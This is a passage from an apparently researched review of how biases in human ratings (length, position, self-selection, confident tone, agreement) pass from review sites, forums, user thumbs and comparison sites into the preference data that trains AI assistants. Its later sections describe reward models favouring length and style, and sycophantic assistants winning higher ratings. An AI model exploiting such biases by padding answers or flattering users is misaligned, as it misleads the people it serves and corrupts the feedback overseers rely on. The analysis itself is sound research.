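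The two results are compatible, because a useful review can also put people off buying. Experiments on what makes a review persuasive are therefore only indirect evidence about helpfulness votes.

### "I recommend it"

Readers also judge a reviewer's expertise from small differences in wording. Grant Packard and Jonah Berger compared explicit endorsements, such as "I recommend it", with implicit ones, such as "I like it". According to the Lazaridis Institute's *Does the language used in online recommendations lead to worse decisions*, people thought reviewers who used explicit endorsements were more expert, which partly explained why those endorsements were more persuasive. But novices were significantly more likely than experts to use explicit endorsements.

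The mistake affected people's choices. The Keller Center's *How Language Shapes Word of Mouth's Impact* reports that endorsements could make people more likely to choose the worse product than if they had read none. This study is better evidence of a harmful shortcut than the Yelp study is of a helpful one, because it compares what readers inferred about reviewers with what the reviewers actually knew. However, it measures which products people chose, and helpfulness votes might not follow the same pattern.

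The effect may not apply everywhere. *"I Love It" Versus "I Recommend It"* argues that explicit endorsements of tourism products are less persuasive than implicit ones, because "I recommend it" reminds readers that someone is trying to influence them. It predicts a smaller difference when readers trust the source.

Actual expertise appears to have a small influence on votes. Hu and Yang found an average correlation of 0.064 between a reviewer's expertise and the helpfulness of the review, less than a third of the correlation for length. Hong and colleagues also found a positive effect. Neither study isolated the effect of what reviewers say about themselves in the text, which anyone can imitate.

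### Angry and anxious reviews

Researchers can also study confidence through the emotions in reviews. Psychologists associate anger with certainty, because angry people tend to think they know what happened and who is to blame. They associate anxiety with uncertainty. If readers simply preferred certainty, they should find angry reviews more helpful than anxious ones.

Yin, Bond and Zhang predicted the reverse. They argued that readers value signs of effort, and expect anxious people to think carefully and angry people to vent. To test this, they took three real complaints about online shops and removed any mention of feelings. In one, the customer had received the wrong laptop battery and was still waiting for a refund three weeks after returning it. The researchers then added an opening sentence, either "My experience with this seller has caused a lot of anxiety" or "I was very angry after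 everything that happened", or added nothing. Each of the 78 students read one anxious, one angry and one neutral complaint and rated the helpfulness of each on a nine-point scale.

Shaft and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 292 students and different complaints. The table shows the average ratings in both experiments.

| Version of the complaint | Original helpfulness rating | Helpfulness rating in the replication |
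|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 7.00 | 6.59 |
| Angry sentence | 7.23 | 7.02 |
| Anxious sentence | 7.57 | 7.35 |

In both experiments, students rated anxious complaints about a third of a point more helpful than angry ones. They also thought the anxious reviewers had put in more effort, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in helpfulness. Students rated angry complaints more helpful than neutral ones, but that difference was statistically significant only in the replication.

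The results are also close to a test of length bias, although neither team designed its study as one. The added sentence contains no facts about the order, yet it raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.8 points. But it also tells readers how the customer felt, which may be worth knowing. Length also cannot explain why the anxious version did better than the angry one, because the two sentences are similarly short.

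If readers reward signs of effort, they may also reward length, since a long review looks like more work. Length would be a poor way to judge text from a language model, which can write a long answer about as easily as a short one.

The preference for anxious reviews is less reliable than it appears from the table. In a second experiment, Yin, Bond and Zhang gave 73 students a single complaint with emotional sentences at the beginning and end. The anxious version had an average rating of 7.33 and the angry one 6.26, a much larger difference than before. When Shaft and colleagues repeated this with 86 students, the ratings were almost identical, at 5.95 and 5.93. In their experiment, only the students' empathy for the reviewer predicted helpfulness, and that empathy did not depend on whether the reviewer was anxious or angry.

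Shaft and colleagues suggest that readers may accept some emotion but dislike too much. This fits *Keep Your Cool or Let It Out* (Yin, Bond and Zhang, 2017), which used App Store reviews and laboratory experiments to show that the effect of emotional intensity diminishes at higher levels. But the suggestion does not explain why students in the original experiment responded so differently to the same added sentences.

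Real votes provide only weak support. On Yahoo! Shopping, neither anxious nor angry words correlated noticeably with the helpfulness ratio. Anxious words showed a positive link only after Yin, Bond and Zhang accounted for other features, such as the star rating and the shop's reputation. On SiteJabber, Shaft and colleagues' estimate implies that a review of average length gets about 6% more helpful votes if it contains one anxious word.

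Even that estimate may be less certain than it appears. Shaft and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes the variance of the vote counts is about equal to their mean. They report a mean of 2.53 and a variance of 2, but also a standard deviation of 4.01, which implies a variance of about 16. If the variance is that large, the model understates the uncertainty, and the link with anxious words could be due to chance. The link with length was about five times as strong relative to its estimated error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

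Another experiment found some preference for emotions that express certainty. In *Consumers' perceived usefulness of online reviews*, 727 participants found happy reviews more useful than hopeful ones, which express less certainty. For products that people buy without much thought, they also found angry reviews more useful than reviews expressing an uncertain negative emotion. Readers may care less about a reviewer's careful thinking when little depends on the purchase.

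Emotion is an imperfect substitute for confidence. Students in the original experiments also saw the angry reviews as more agitated and more negative than the anxious ones, so the reviews differed in more than certainty. A reviewer can be furious about a late parcel but unsure who was at fault, or calm but wrong about how a camera works. A direct test would keep the facts and emotion the same, vary only how sure the reviewer sounds, and include some confident reviews that are wrong.

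## Which of these distortions can reach the ratings that train assistants?

Community votes can pass on every distortion that researchers have found on forums and review sites. Two of these, the advantage of posting early and the influence of earlier votes, have almost no effect on the other main sources of ratings (paid comparisons, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, and public comparison sites). Answers in those sources do not compete for readers over weeks or months, and raters see no tally of earlier votes. The order in which two answers appear can still influence a choice, and self-selection is a serious problem wherever rating is optional.

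| Source | Early posting | Visible earlier votes | Position | Self-selected raters | Length, tone and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | No | No | Order of the answers | Slight | Possible |
| Thumbs from users | No | No | Place in the conversation | Severe | Possible |
| Public comparison sites | No | No | Order of the answers | Yes, and they choose the questions | Possible |
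| Community votes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |

### Paid comparisons

Paid raters usually compare two answers, but some projects show them more. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 participants wrote their own requests, saw answers from up to four AI models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Crowdworkers choose whether to sign up for such a study, but not which answers to rate. Every answer is read and rated by everyone who sees it, so only the raters' judgment varies.

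Position bias can still affect ratings through the order of the answers on the screen. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset of paid ratings, the second response had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). When raters later compared the responses directly, they favoured the second to a similar extent. Burghardt and colleagues also found that people choosing between two answers favoured the second, the opposite of what happens in long lists. But the order may not be the cause in HelpSteer2 if the second response more often came from a better model.

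Excluding ties, raters favoured the second response about 54% of the time. Developers can stop a reward model from learning this preference by randomising the order. The model scores each response separately, without information about its position on the screen, so it cannot learn to prefer a response for being second.

Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A to answer B if order had no effect. An order effect as large as the one in HelpSteer2 would raise A's share to about 73% when A comes second and lower it to about 67% when A comes first. If the order is random, the average is still almost exactly 70%. A fixed order is more dangerous. If a company always put its newest model's answer second, the reward model would learn to favour that model's style partly because of votes the answers won by coming second.

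### Can conformity return through quality control?

Raters cannot follow a vote tally they do not see, but the company managing them could produce similar conformity. It may give them written guidelines, check how often they agree with colleagues, and discard judgments that differ from the rest.

Shared guidelines probably make raters agree more because they all apply the same rules, not because they copy one another. If the rules are wrong about what users need, every rater will make the same mistake, and hiring more raters will not reveal it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

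Agreement targets could do more harm. If a company rewards raters for agreeing with each other, the raters have a reason to guess the popular choice instead of giving their own opinion. Players who guessed Reddit scores in GuessTheKarma showed that people can do this to some extent, but it is conjecture that paid raters do it. The raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, at least, were far from unanimous, with an agreement of 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

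The evidence that developers discard disagreement is firmer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* leaves out tasks where the raters' answers gave no confident estimate of which response was preferred. This removes careless work and badly written tasks, but it also exaggerates consensus, even if the raters never influence one another.

For example, suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that a company asks three people about each of many such pairs and keeps only the unanimous results. All three choose A with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and all three choose B with probability 0.3³, or 0.027, so A wins about 93% of the pairs the company keeps. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward difference that fits these results is ln(0.343/0.027), or 2.54, three times the 0.85 that fits the original 70%. The reward model would predict that almost everybody prefers A, although 30% of people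 prefer B. Most filters are less strict and exaggerate the preference less.

Developers can also filter human judgments with an existing reward model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *WorldPM*, a paper from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. They dropped pairs of forum answers where the reward model disagreed with the votes. Models trained only on the dropped pairs learned nearly the reverse of the usual preferences, and picked the answer that Chatbot Arena's voters preferred only about 38% of the time. The researchers conclude that such a filter keeps whatever matches the reward model's standards, and that developers should treat the contradictory votes as real preferences rather than noise.

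Their experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The results could have been much the same if every vote had been random. Half the votes would have matched the reward model by chance and half would have contradicted it, and a model trained on the contradictions would have learned the opposite of the reward model. Whether the discarded votes were noise or sincere opinions, the remaining labels are the ones the existing reward model would have given, so they conform to a machine that may itself have learned from an earlier group of raters.

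### Thumbs from users

A user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is rating an answer to their own request in a private conversation. They normally see no second answer to compare it with and no count of earlier ratings. Each answer also has only one reader, so exposure cannot vary as it does on a page of reviews. The main problem with these ratings is that very few users give them.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. Users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). Han and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbot, who can hold down a message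 to add a heart, did so for about one message in a thousand.

The low rate of clicking matters because the evidence suggests that clicks don't come from typical users at typical moments. Hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often added one to end a conversation warmly. An answer's place in the conversation can therefore affect its rating, much as a review's place on the page affects its helpfulness votes.

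Different kinds of feedback also attract different people. Hearts miss the complaints, which do appear in the developers' follow-up messages. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of those messages, about 7% of all turns were negative and only 1% positive. Someone with a bad answer often has to write again to get a better one, while a satisfied user can leave, so follow-up messages miss much of the satisfaction.

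Thumbs may also miss some of the worst answers. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) gave people scenarios in which an AI feature had gone wrong. They readily chose the thumbs for an unhelpful or irrelevant response. When the response seemed harmful or the problem seemed technical, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting.

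Users also can't mark down a problem they haven't noticed, and a rating given straight after an answer can't reflect what they find out later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with an AI assistant. When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant, the share of thumbs up was above average. When the assistant had distorted users' value judgments or actions, the share was well below average, and those conversations often contained signs of regret.

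Even so, thumbs and hearts contain some information about satisfaction. At Meta, users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the figure was 5%. But in the Asta data, users who clicked on links in a report were more likely to return than users who gave a thumbs up, so a rating was not the best sign of a useful report.

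The way developers treat missing reactions can make self-selection worse. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, each labelled 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the training data. A good answer that nobody reacted to has the same label as a bad one. Suppose 3 in 1,000 warm farewells get a heart, but only 1 in 1,000 correct answers about tax do. The reward model will score farewells higher even if every user was satisfied with both. The researchers noticed a related problem, that the model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

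### Public comparison sites in 2026

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, still hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026. Visitors can also compare named models of their choice, but Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the public ranking, which the site calculates with the Bradley-Terry formula.

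Hiding the names matters because the ranking is public. A visitor who knew which answer came from the top-ranked model might favour it, just as forum members favour a comment with a high score. Some visitors may still recognise a model by its style, so hiding the names probably doesn't prevent this bias completely.

Hiding names does not reduce self-selection. Arena describes its voters as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but anyone can take part, and Arena does not draw a sample of the population. Visitors also choose the questions and may vote as often as they like. If all votes count equally, someone who votes 200 times on answers about programming has 200 times the influence of someone who votes once on answers about a medical letter. PRISM recruited participants for diversity, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the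 United States, which at least limits self-selection.

Some votes may also be careless. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 Arena votes on websites built by AI models, and kept a vote only if the user had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. It also dropped every tie. The time limits probably remove a lot of random clicking. Dropping ties, however, removes voters who saw no difference and makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they were.

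These votes affect AI assistants in two ways. Developers can train on them, because Arena shares some of its feedback with model developers, according to its *How It Works*. Developers can also use the votes to choose between models. Companies test unreleased versions on the site under codenames, and a company that releases the version with the most votes is selecting for whatever voters like, even if it never trains on the votes. In an earlier announcement, Arena, then called LMArena, wrote that users' preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

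Arena's business has grown quickly. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major lab uses the ranking and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. Yupp, a rival, closed in March 2026 despite having attracted more than 1.3 million users, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (IT之家, 2026). Academic researchers also use Arena's public data. For example, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used 140,000 Arena votes to build a test of whether reward models favour style.

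### How forum votes became preference pairs

Researchers turned to forums because paid comparisons are expensive and forums had already collected millions of votes. An early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

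Answers with a negative vote total score −1. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 15 scores 4, so an answer has to roughly double its votes to gain a point. Answers with 12 and 14 upvotes both score 4, so the formula sensibly ignores that small difference. Acceptance adds about as much as doubling the votes. Burghardt and colleagues found that acceptance also attracts further votes, so the formula partly counts it twice.

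The paper used 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. For Reddit, the researchers labelled the comment with more upvotes as the better one. An old comment at the top of the page could therefore beat a better one that few people had seen, and the reward model would learn from the result as if readers had compared the two.

Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset*, tried to remove the early-arrival advantage. The dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. If the earlier comment has the higher score, it may only have had more time and more readers. If the later one does, it won despite that disadvantage. (One line of the dataset's description states the rule backwards,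 but the explanation and the data fields agree on this version.)

### What the Stanford rule removes and what it leaves

Suppose that four comments answer a question about baking. To keep the example simple, nobody casts a downvote.

| Comment | Posted | Readers | Share of readers who upvote | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| B | 10:00 | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| C | 11:00 | 1,400 | 5% | 70 |
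| D | 14:00 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Comment C has the most readers because of luck. One of the first people to see it upvoted it, and Reddit moved it to the top of the page.

Readers like B and D best, but a plain count of votes puts D last. The Stanford rule drops all three pairs that include D, because D is the latest comment and has the lowest score. This prevents three false labels that would rank D below A, B and C, when it is better than A and C and as good as B. The rule keeps the pair in which B beats A, and that label is correct because B scored higher even though fewer people read it.

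However, the rule also keeps the pairs in which C beats A and B, because C was posted later than both and has more votes. Yet readers like C no more than A and only half as much as B. The rule works if the earlier comment had at least as many readers as the later one, but a lucky upvote or a high place on the page can give the later comment more readers. Displayed scores can cause the same error without changing the number of readers, if they make people more willing to upvote.

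The rule also removes true labels along with false ones. D is better than A but never appears in the data, and a good early comment can't count as better than a poor late one. The dataset also requires every comment to have at least one upvote, which excludes good comments that nobody noticed.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge herding and credit Greg Stoddard, one of the researchers behind GuessTheKarma, with pointing it out. They warn that their labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

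They also suggest training only on pairs with a large gap, such as those where one comment has twice the score of the other. In their test on a cooking forum, this made a model better at predicting most of the remaining votes. The results in *WorldPM* are less clear. Models trained on Stack Exchange pairs that differed by one or two votes predicted Arena users' choices about as well (63.1%) as models trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more (62.5%). On RewardBench, a test of reward models that includes reasoning and safety, the models trained on small gaps did worse, at 79.9% against 85.2%. A large gap is less likely to be random, but it may reflect a larger difference in exposure rather than a better answer.

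### How much forum data is still in use?

Forum votes remain common in research. *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's successor to its earlier dataset, has more than a million entries and adds votes from Stack Exchange. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes another public collection, which labels pairs of Stack Exchange answers by their upvotes and by whether the asker accepted them.

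*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses the original Stanford data to train and test models. It judges the results with SteamSHP, a reward model that the Stanford team trained partly on the same collection of votes. If those votes favour some irrelevant feature, learning that feature can raise a model's test score.

*WorldPM* provides the clearest evidence that forum votes are used commercially. Its researchers collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, using upvotes minus downvotes and counting acceptance as one extra upvote. The paper describes no rule about posting times. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then on the company's own preference data, and used it to develop an assistant. The assistant scored about 1 to 8 points higher on the company's tests than it did with a reward model that had not been trained on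 the forum votes. Its creative writing score, for example, rose from 73.5 to 78.1.

Stack Exchange votes seem to be a better source than Reddit votes. With 800,000 training pairs from each site, the Stack Exchange model predicted Arena users' choices 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2%, and the Reddit model 55.1%, which is barely better than chance. This may be partly because Reddit ranks and hides comments by score. But its members also vote for jokes and stories, which would be poor training for an assistant even if every comment had the same number of readers.

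Leading developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, so it is hard to know how many assistants released in 2026 learned from forum votes. The votes' influence has probably declined because, as Wang, Lin and colleagues note, developers now depend less on reward models for mathematics and code. The forum data is also ageing, since the original Stanford dataset contains only posts from before 2023 and Stack Overflow now receives few new questions.

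## Do people who rate assistants favour long, confident and agreeable answers?

People who rate AI assistants tend to prefer longer answers, and they give lower marks to an assistant that challenges their opinions. There is less evidence about confident wording. As with reviews, it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of useful content.

### Length in a widely used dataset

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is one of the best-known public collections of preference pairs. People talked to an assistant, saw two possible replies and chose one. Oprea and Bâra (2026) analysed the collection of about 169,000 pairs in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. The preferred texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. In most pairs, the two lengths were nearly equal.

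Both averages probably include the earlier conversation, because the dataset repeats it before each reply. If so, the replies themselves would be much shorter than 900 characters. The gap would still be only 16 characters, because the repeated text adds the same amount to both averages, but it would be more than 1.7% of the replies' length.

People may prefer longer replies even when the average gap in length is small. Suppose the two replies in every pair differed by 20 words, and people chose the longer one 57% of the time. The preferred reply would be longer by an average of 20 × (0.57 − 0.43), or 2.8 words, which is almost exactly the gap in Anthropic's data. That dataset also mixes two tasks. In some comparisons people picked the more helpful reply, and in others they picked the more harmful one. The dataset counts the more harmful reply as rejected, so the preferred reply in those comparisons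 may well be a short refusal. To measure the preference for length, researchers need to know how often people choose the longer reply and how much longer it is.

### Style control on comparison sites

Arena estimates the effect of length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula that it uses to rank models. The site's founders, a research group called LMSYS, introduced this "style control" in August 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the formula becomes

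ln(odds that A beats B) = a − b + γd

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. LMSYS defined d as (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B), then rescaled it so that one unit is one standard deviation. Lengths are in tokens (words or pieces of words). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The formula treats headings, lists and bold text in the same way.

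γ is positive if a model does better than usual against a given rival when its answer is longer than usual. The formula gives each model its own strength, so γ doesn't simply reflect some good models writing long answers.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to votes on a much smaller site. Ten AI agents had each trained a chat model from the same starting point, and visitors compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The agents then had three more days to improve their models before a second round of voting. The table converts each γ into the share of votes an answer would get against one from an equally strong model if the first answer were one standard deviation higher on that feature and equal on the others.

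| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56% | 54% | 60% |
| List items | 51% | 57% | 56% |
| Headings | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| Bold text | 50% | 56% | 50% |

The figures for RSI Arena are rough because they come from 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The first-round figure for length could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 59%. The formula also doesn't reliably separate the effects of different features, since long answers usually contain more lists and bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

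Without adjustment, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round of RSI Arena. This is much more than we would expect from the table, probably because the weaker models also tended to write less. One typically answered in only 61 tokens. The 72% therefore reflects substantial differences in quality as well as length.

The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. The votes were on answers in French from more than 100 models. The analysis estimates the effects of length, formatting and language together. An answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into one of 52% to 48%. The figure was 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words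 within each stretch of 50 words.

The 8.3% probably understates the preference for length. The researchers' formula also includes the share of different words in the whole answer, which falls as an answer gets longer because words recur. Voters appeared to favour a low share, which is largely the same as favouring a long answer, so the formula splits the effect of length between two features. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that these estimates overlap too much to have a simple interpretation, and that a longer answer may also be more complete.

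### How style control changes the rankings

Suppose model A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A gets 56% of the votes. Using Arena's 2024 estimate of the effect of length, style control would attribute all of this lead to length and rate the two models as equal. If A got only 53%, style control would rate it below B.

When LMSYS first applied the method to both length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Those models are out of date, but rankings based on the French votes are still sensitive to style. After an adjustment for formatting alone, a version of Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also included length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

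These movements look larger than the changes in the underlying ratings. The French ratings before and after the full adjustment had a correlation of 0.931, so the voters' favourite models mostly stayed near the top. In the middle of a list of 116 models, many have almost the same rating, and a small change can move one past a dozen others. In the first round of RSI Arena, style control cut the lead of a reference model from NVIDIA over the best agent-trained model from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) to one (1,095 to 1,094).

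Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. A company therefore gains less in the public ranking by making its model wordier. However, the adjustment doesn't change the votes themselves, so a reward model trained on them without a similar correction will still learn to score longer answers higher.

It is unclear whether adjusting a ranking for style improves it. If voters were only rewarding padding, the adjustment should bring the ranking closer to models' scores on tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with such outside measures and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing both. LMSYS acknowledged the same difficulty in 2024, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Style control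 can't separate the two effects.

### When a longer answer deserves to win

Raters are arguably often right to prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to reduce length bias in reward models, but notes that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. Removing every link between length and preference would therefore remove some of what people want.

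The PRISM ratings offer some evidence that people favour longer answers. Chen and colleagues compared each of 29,347 answers with other answers to the same request. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher out of 100, after controlling for the model that wrote it and eleven other features. Length had the largest effect of any feature, ahead of relevance to the request (3.69 points) and lists and headings (1.93). Later in each conversation, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points.

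Half of the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, so an extra sentence often added something useful. The effect of length on ratings grew by 1.38 points with each standard deviation in the length of the request, and it was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, where a fair answer has to cover several views. Raters seem to have valued length most where there was more to answer, although a long request doesn't always call for a long answer. The data come from late 2023, when models wrote much less than today's assistants do, and raters may be less keen on extra words when answers are already long.

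Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came closer to an experiment on length. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to choose between pairs. The better answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so it is hard to tell from the lawyers' choices whether they favoured quality or length.

The researchers therefore kept the best answer to each task and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the best answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new version was 1,300. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of them again with the longer versions. They had preferred the best answer 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, where it was longer, but only 43.7% of the time in the new pairs, where it was shorter.

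Yang and colleagues split these results into two parts. Let L be the advantage that an answer gets from being longer, and Q the advantage it gets from everything else, both in percentage points. If reversing the lengths changes only the direction of L, then

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the best answers' original lead came from something connected with length. With only twelve lawyers, L could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 21 points.

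Even this experiment doesn't isolate length bias, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They asked the model for more words but not for padding, so the new versions may have contained useful analysis that the old ones lacked. The label "excellent" also meant only that the model had written the answer under better instructions. One result does suggest that lawyers used length as a rough cue. In the original comparisons, they chose the better answer about as often when the two answers differed in length by a few hundred words or fewer (64.0%) as when they differed by about a thousand or more (65.7%). If the lawyers had been responding to the amount of extra analysis, a larger gap might have had a larger effect.

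### Length bias in reward models and AI judges

Software that stands in for human raters can weigh length differently from people. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs and used it to score 4,000 answers. The scores rose strongly with length, even though the preferred texts in the training data were only slightly longer on average.

Newer reward models can be biased towards short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick a correct answer over an incorrect one as the length of the correct answer varied. An older model did no better than chance at normal lengths but often picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Some newer models, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for length, tended to favour short wrong answers over correct ones. Every model tested had some statistically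 significant length bias.

AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, still tend to favour long ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, and up to three places better in longer simulated conversations. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared people and AI judges on answers in several languages. Both slightly preferred the longer answer, people a little more than the judges, and the preference weakened when the answers differed by more than 100 words.

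*From Lists to Emojis* found that preference models also favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Liu and colleagues, who developed BiasReducer, tested five reward models on Arena votes in which style conflicted with the voter's choice. Before any correction, the models agreed with the voter only 20.3% to 50.7% of the time. A reward model can therefore miss many of the cases in which people were not swayed by presentation. Because the test used only such votes, it does not show that reward models rely on style more than people generally do.

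### Confident answers

Raters can only mark down errors they notice, and a confident tone may make errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues (2024) tested this by having language models write more and less assertive answers and asking crowdworkers to mark the errors. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people judged the assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

Suppose 20% of answers contain a factual error, regardless of tone. If raters catch half of the errors in hedged answers but only a quarter of those in assertive ones, they will find errors in 10% of hedged answers and 5% of assertive ones. Assertive answers will seem to contain errors half as often, and a reward model trained on these judgments will learn to treat an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy.

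Later evidence on hedged wording is less worrying. Chen and colleagues counted cautious phrases and caveats in the PRISM answers and found that they made almost no difference to ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in these phrases raised an answer's rating by 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI did lower ratings, by 2.14 points, but this is a separate issue from hedging, since a user who gets no answer has good reason to be dissatisfied.

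The two findings can both be true. Raters may not mind caveats, yet may check an answer less carefully when it has none. The PRISM study also counted caveats of every kind, though a warning to see a doctor is different from an admission that the answer might be wrong. The study can't show whether the caveats were justified, because nobody checked the facts in the answers.

Raters may also take length as a sign of knowledge. PRISM participants rated how factual and informative their chosen answer was, and they gave longer answers higher scores. The number of figures and names per 100 words made little difference. If people judge accuracy partly by length, a long wrong answer has an advantage over a short correct one, even when neither sounds especially confident.

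Asking raters to consider accuracy separately may not solve the problem. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. The paper proposed scoring accuracy and other qualities separately instead of giving one overall score. This improved language models' judgments, especially about accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. A separate question about accuracy helps only if the rater knows the answer or looks it up.

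### Agreeable answers

Sharma and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label answers in existing preference data for features such as accuracy, friendliness and agreement with the user, then estimated which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. This finding is directly relevant to sycophancy, and is the closest equivalent in ratings of assistants to the agreement bias in helpfulness votes.

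Preference data of this kind can't fully separate agreement from quality, because users are often right and a good answer will then agree with them. More recent studies have therefore assigned people to assistants that differ in how readily they take the user's side.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in the first study read answers to hypothetical situations, and those in the second talked to an assistant live. In both studies, people who got sycophantic answers rated their quality about 9% higher than people who got non-sycophantic answers did. They also trusted the assistant's competence more, by 6% in the first study and 8% in the second.

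In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each had a short conversation with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the assistants made a clear difference.

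People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their assistant gave the most useful advice. This suggests that the wording of the question affects the ratings developers collect. Raters asked which answer is "better" may be reporting which one they found more pleasant, and asking about useful advice instead might produce a smaller preference for agreement.

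In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with one of four versions of an assistant: an ordinary one, an objective one and two with different degrees of sycophancy. On five-point scales, the ordinary version scored 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, while the objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73. The ordinary version also scored higher than both sycophantic ones, so making the assistant more sycophantic than usual did not raise its average ratings.

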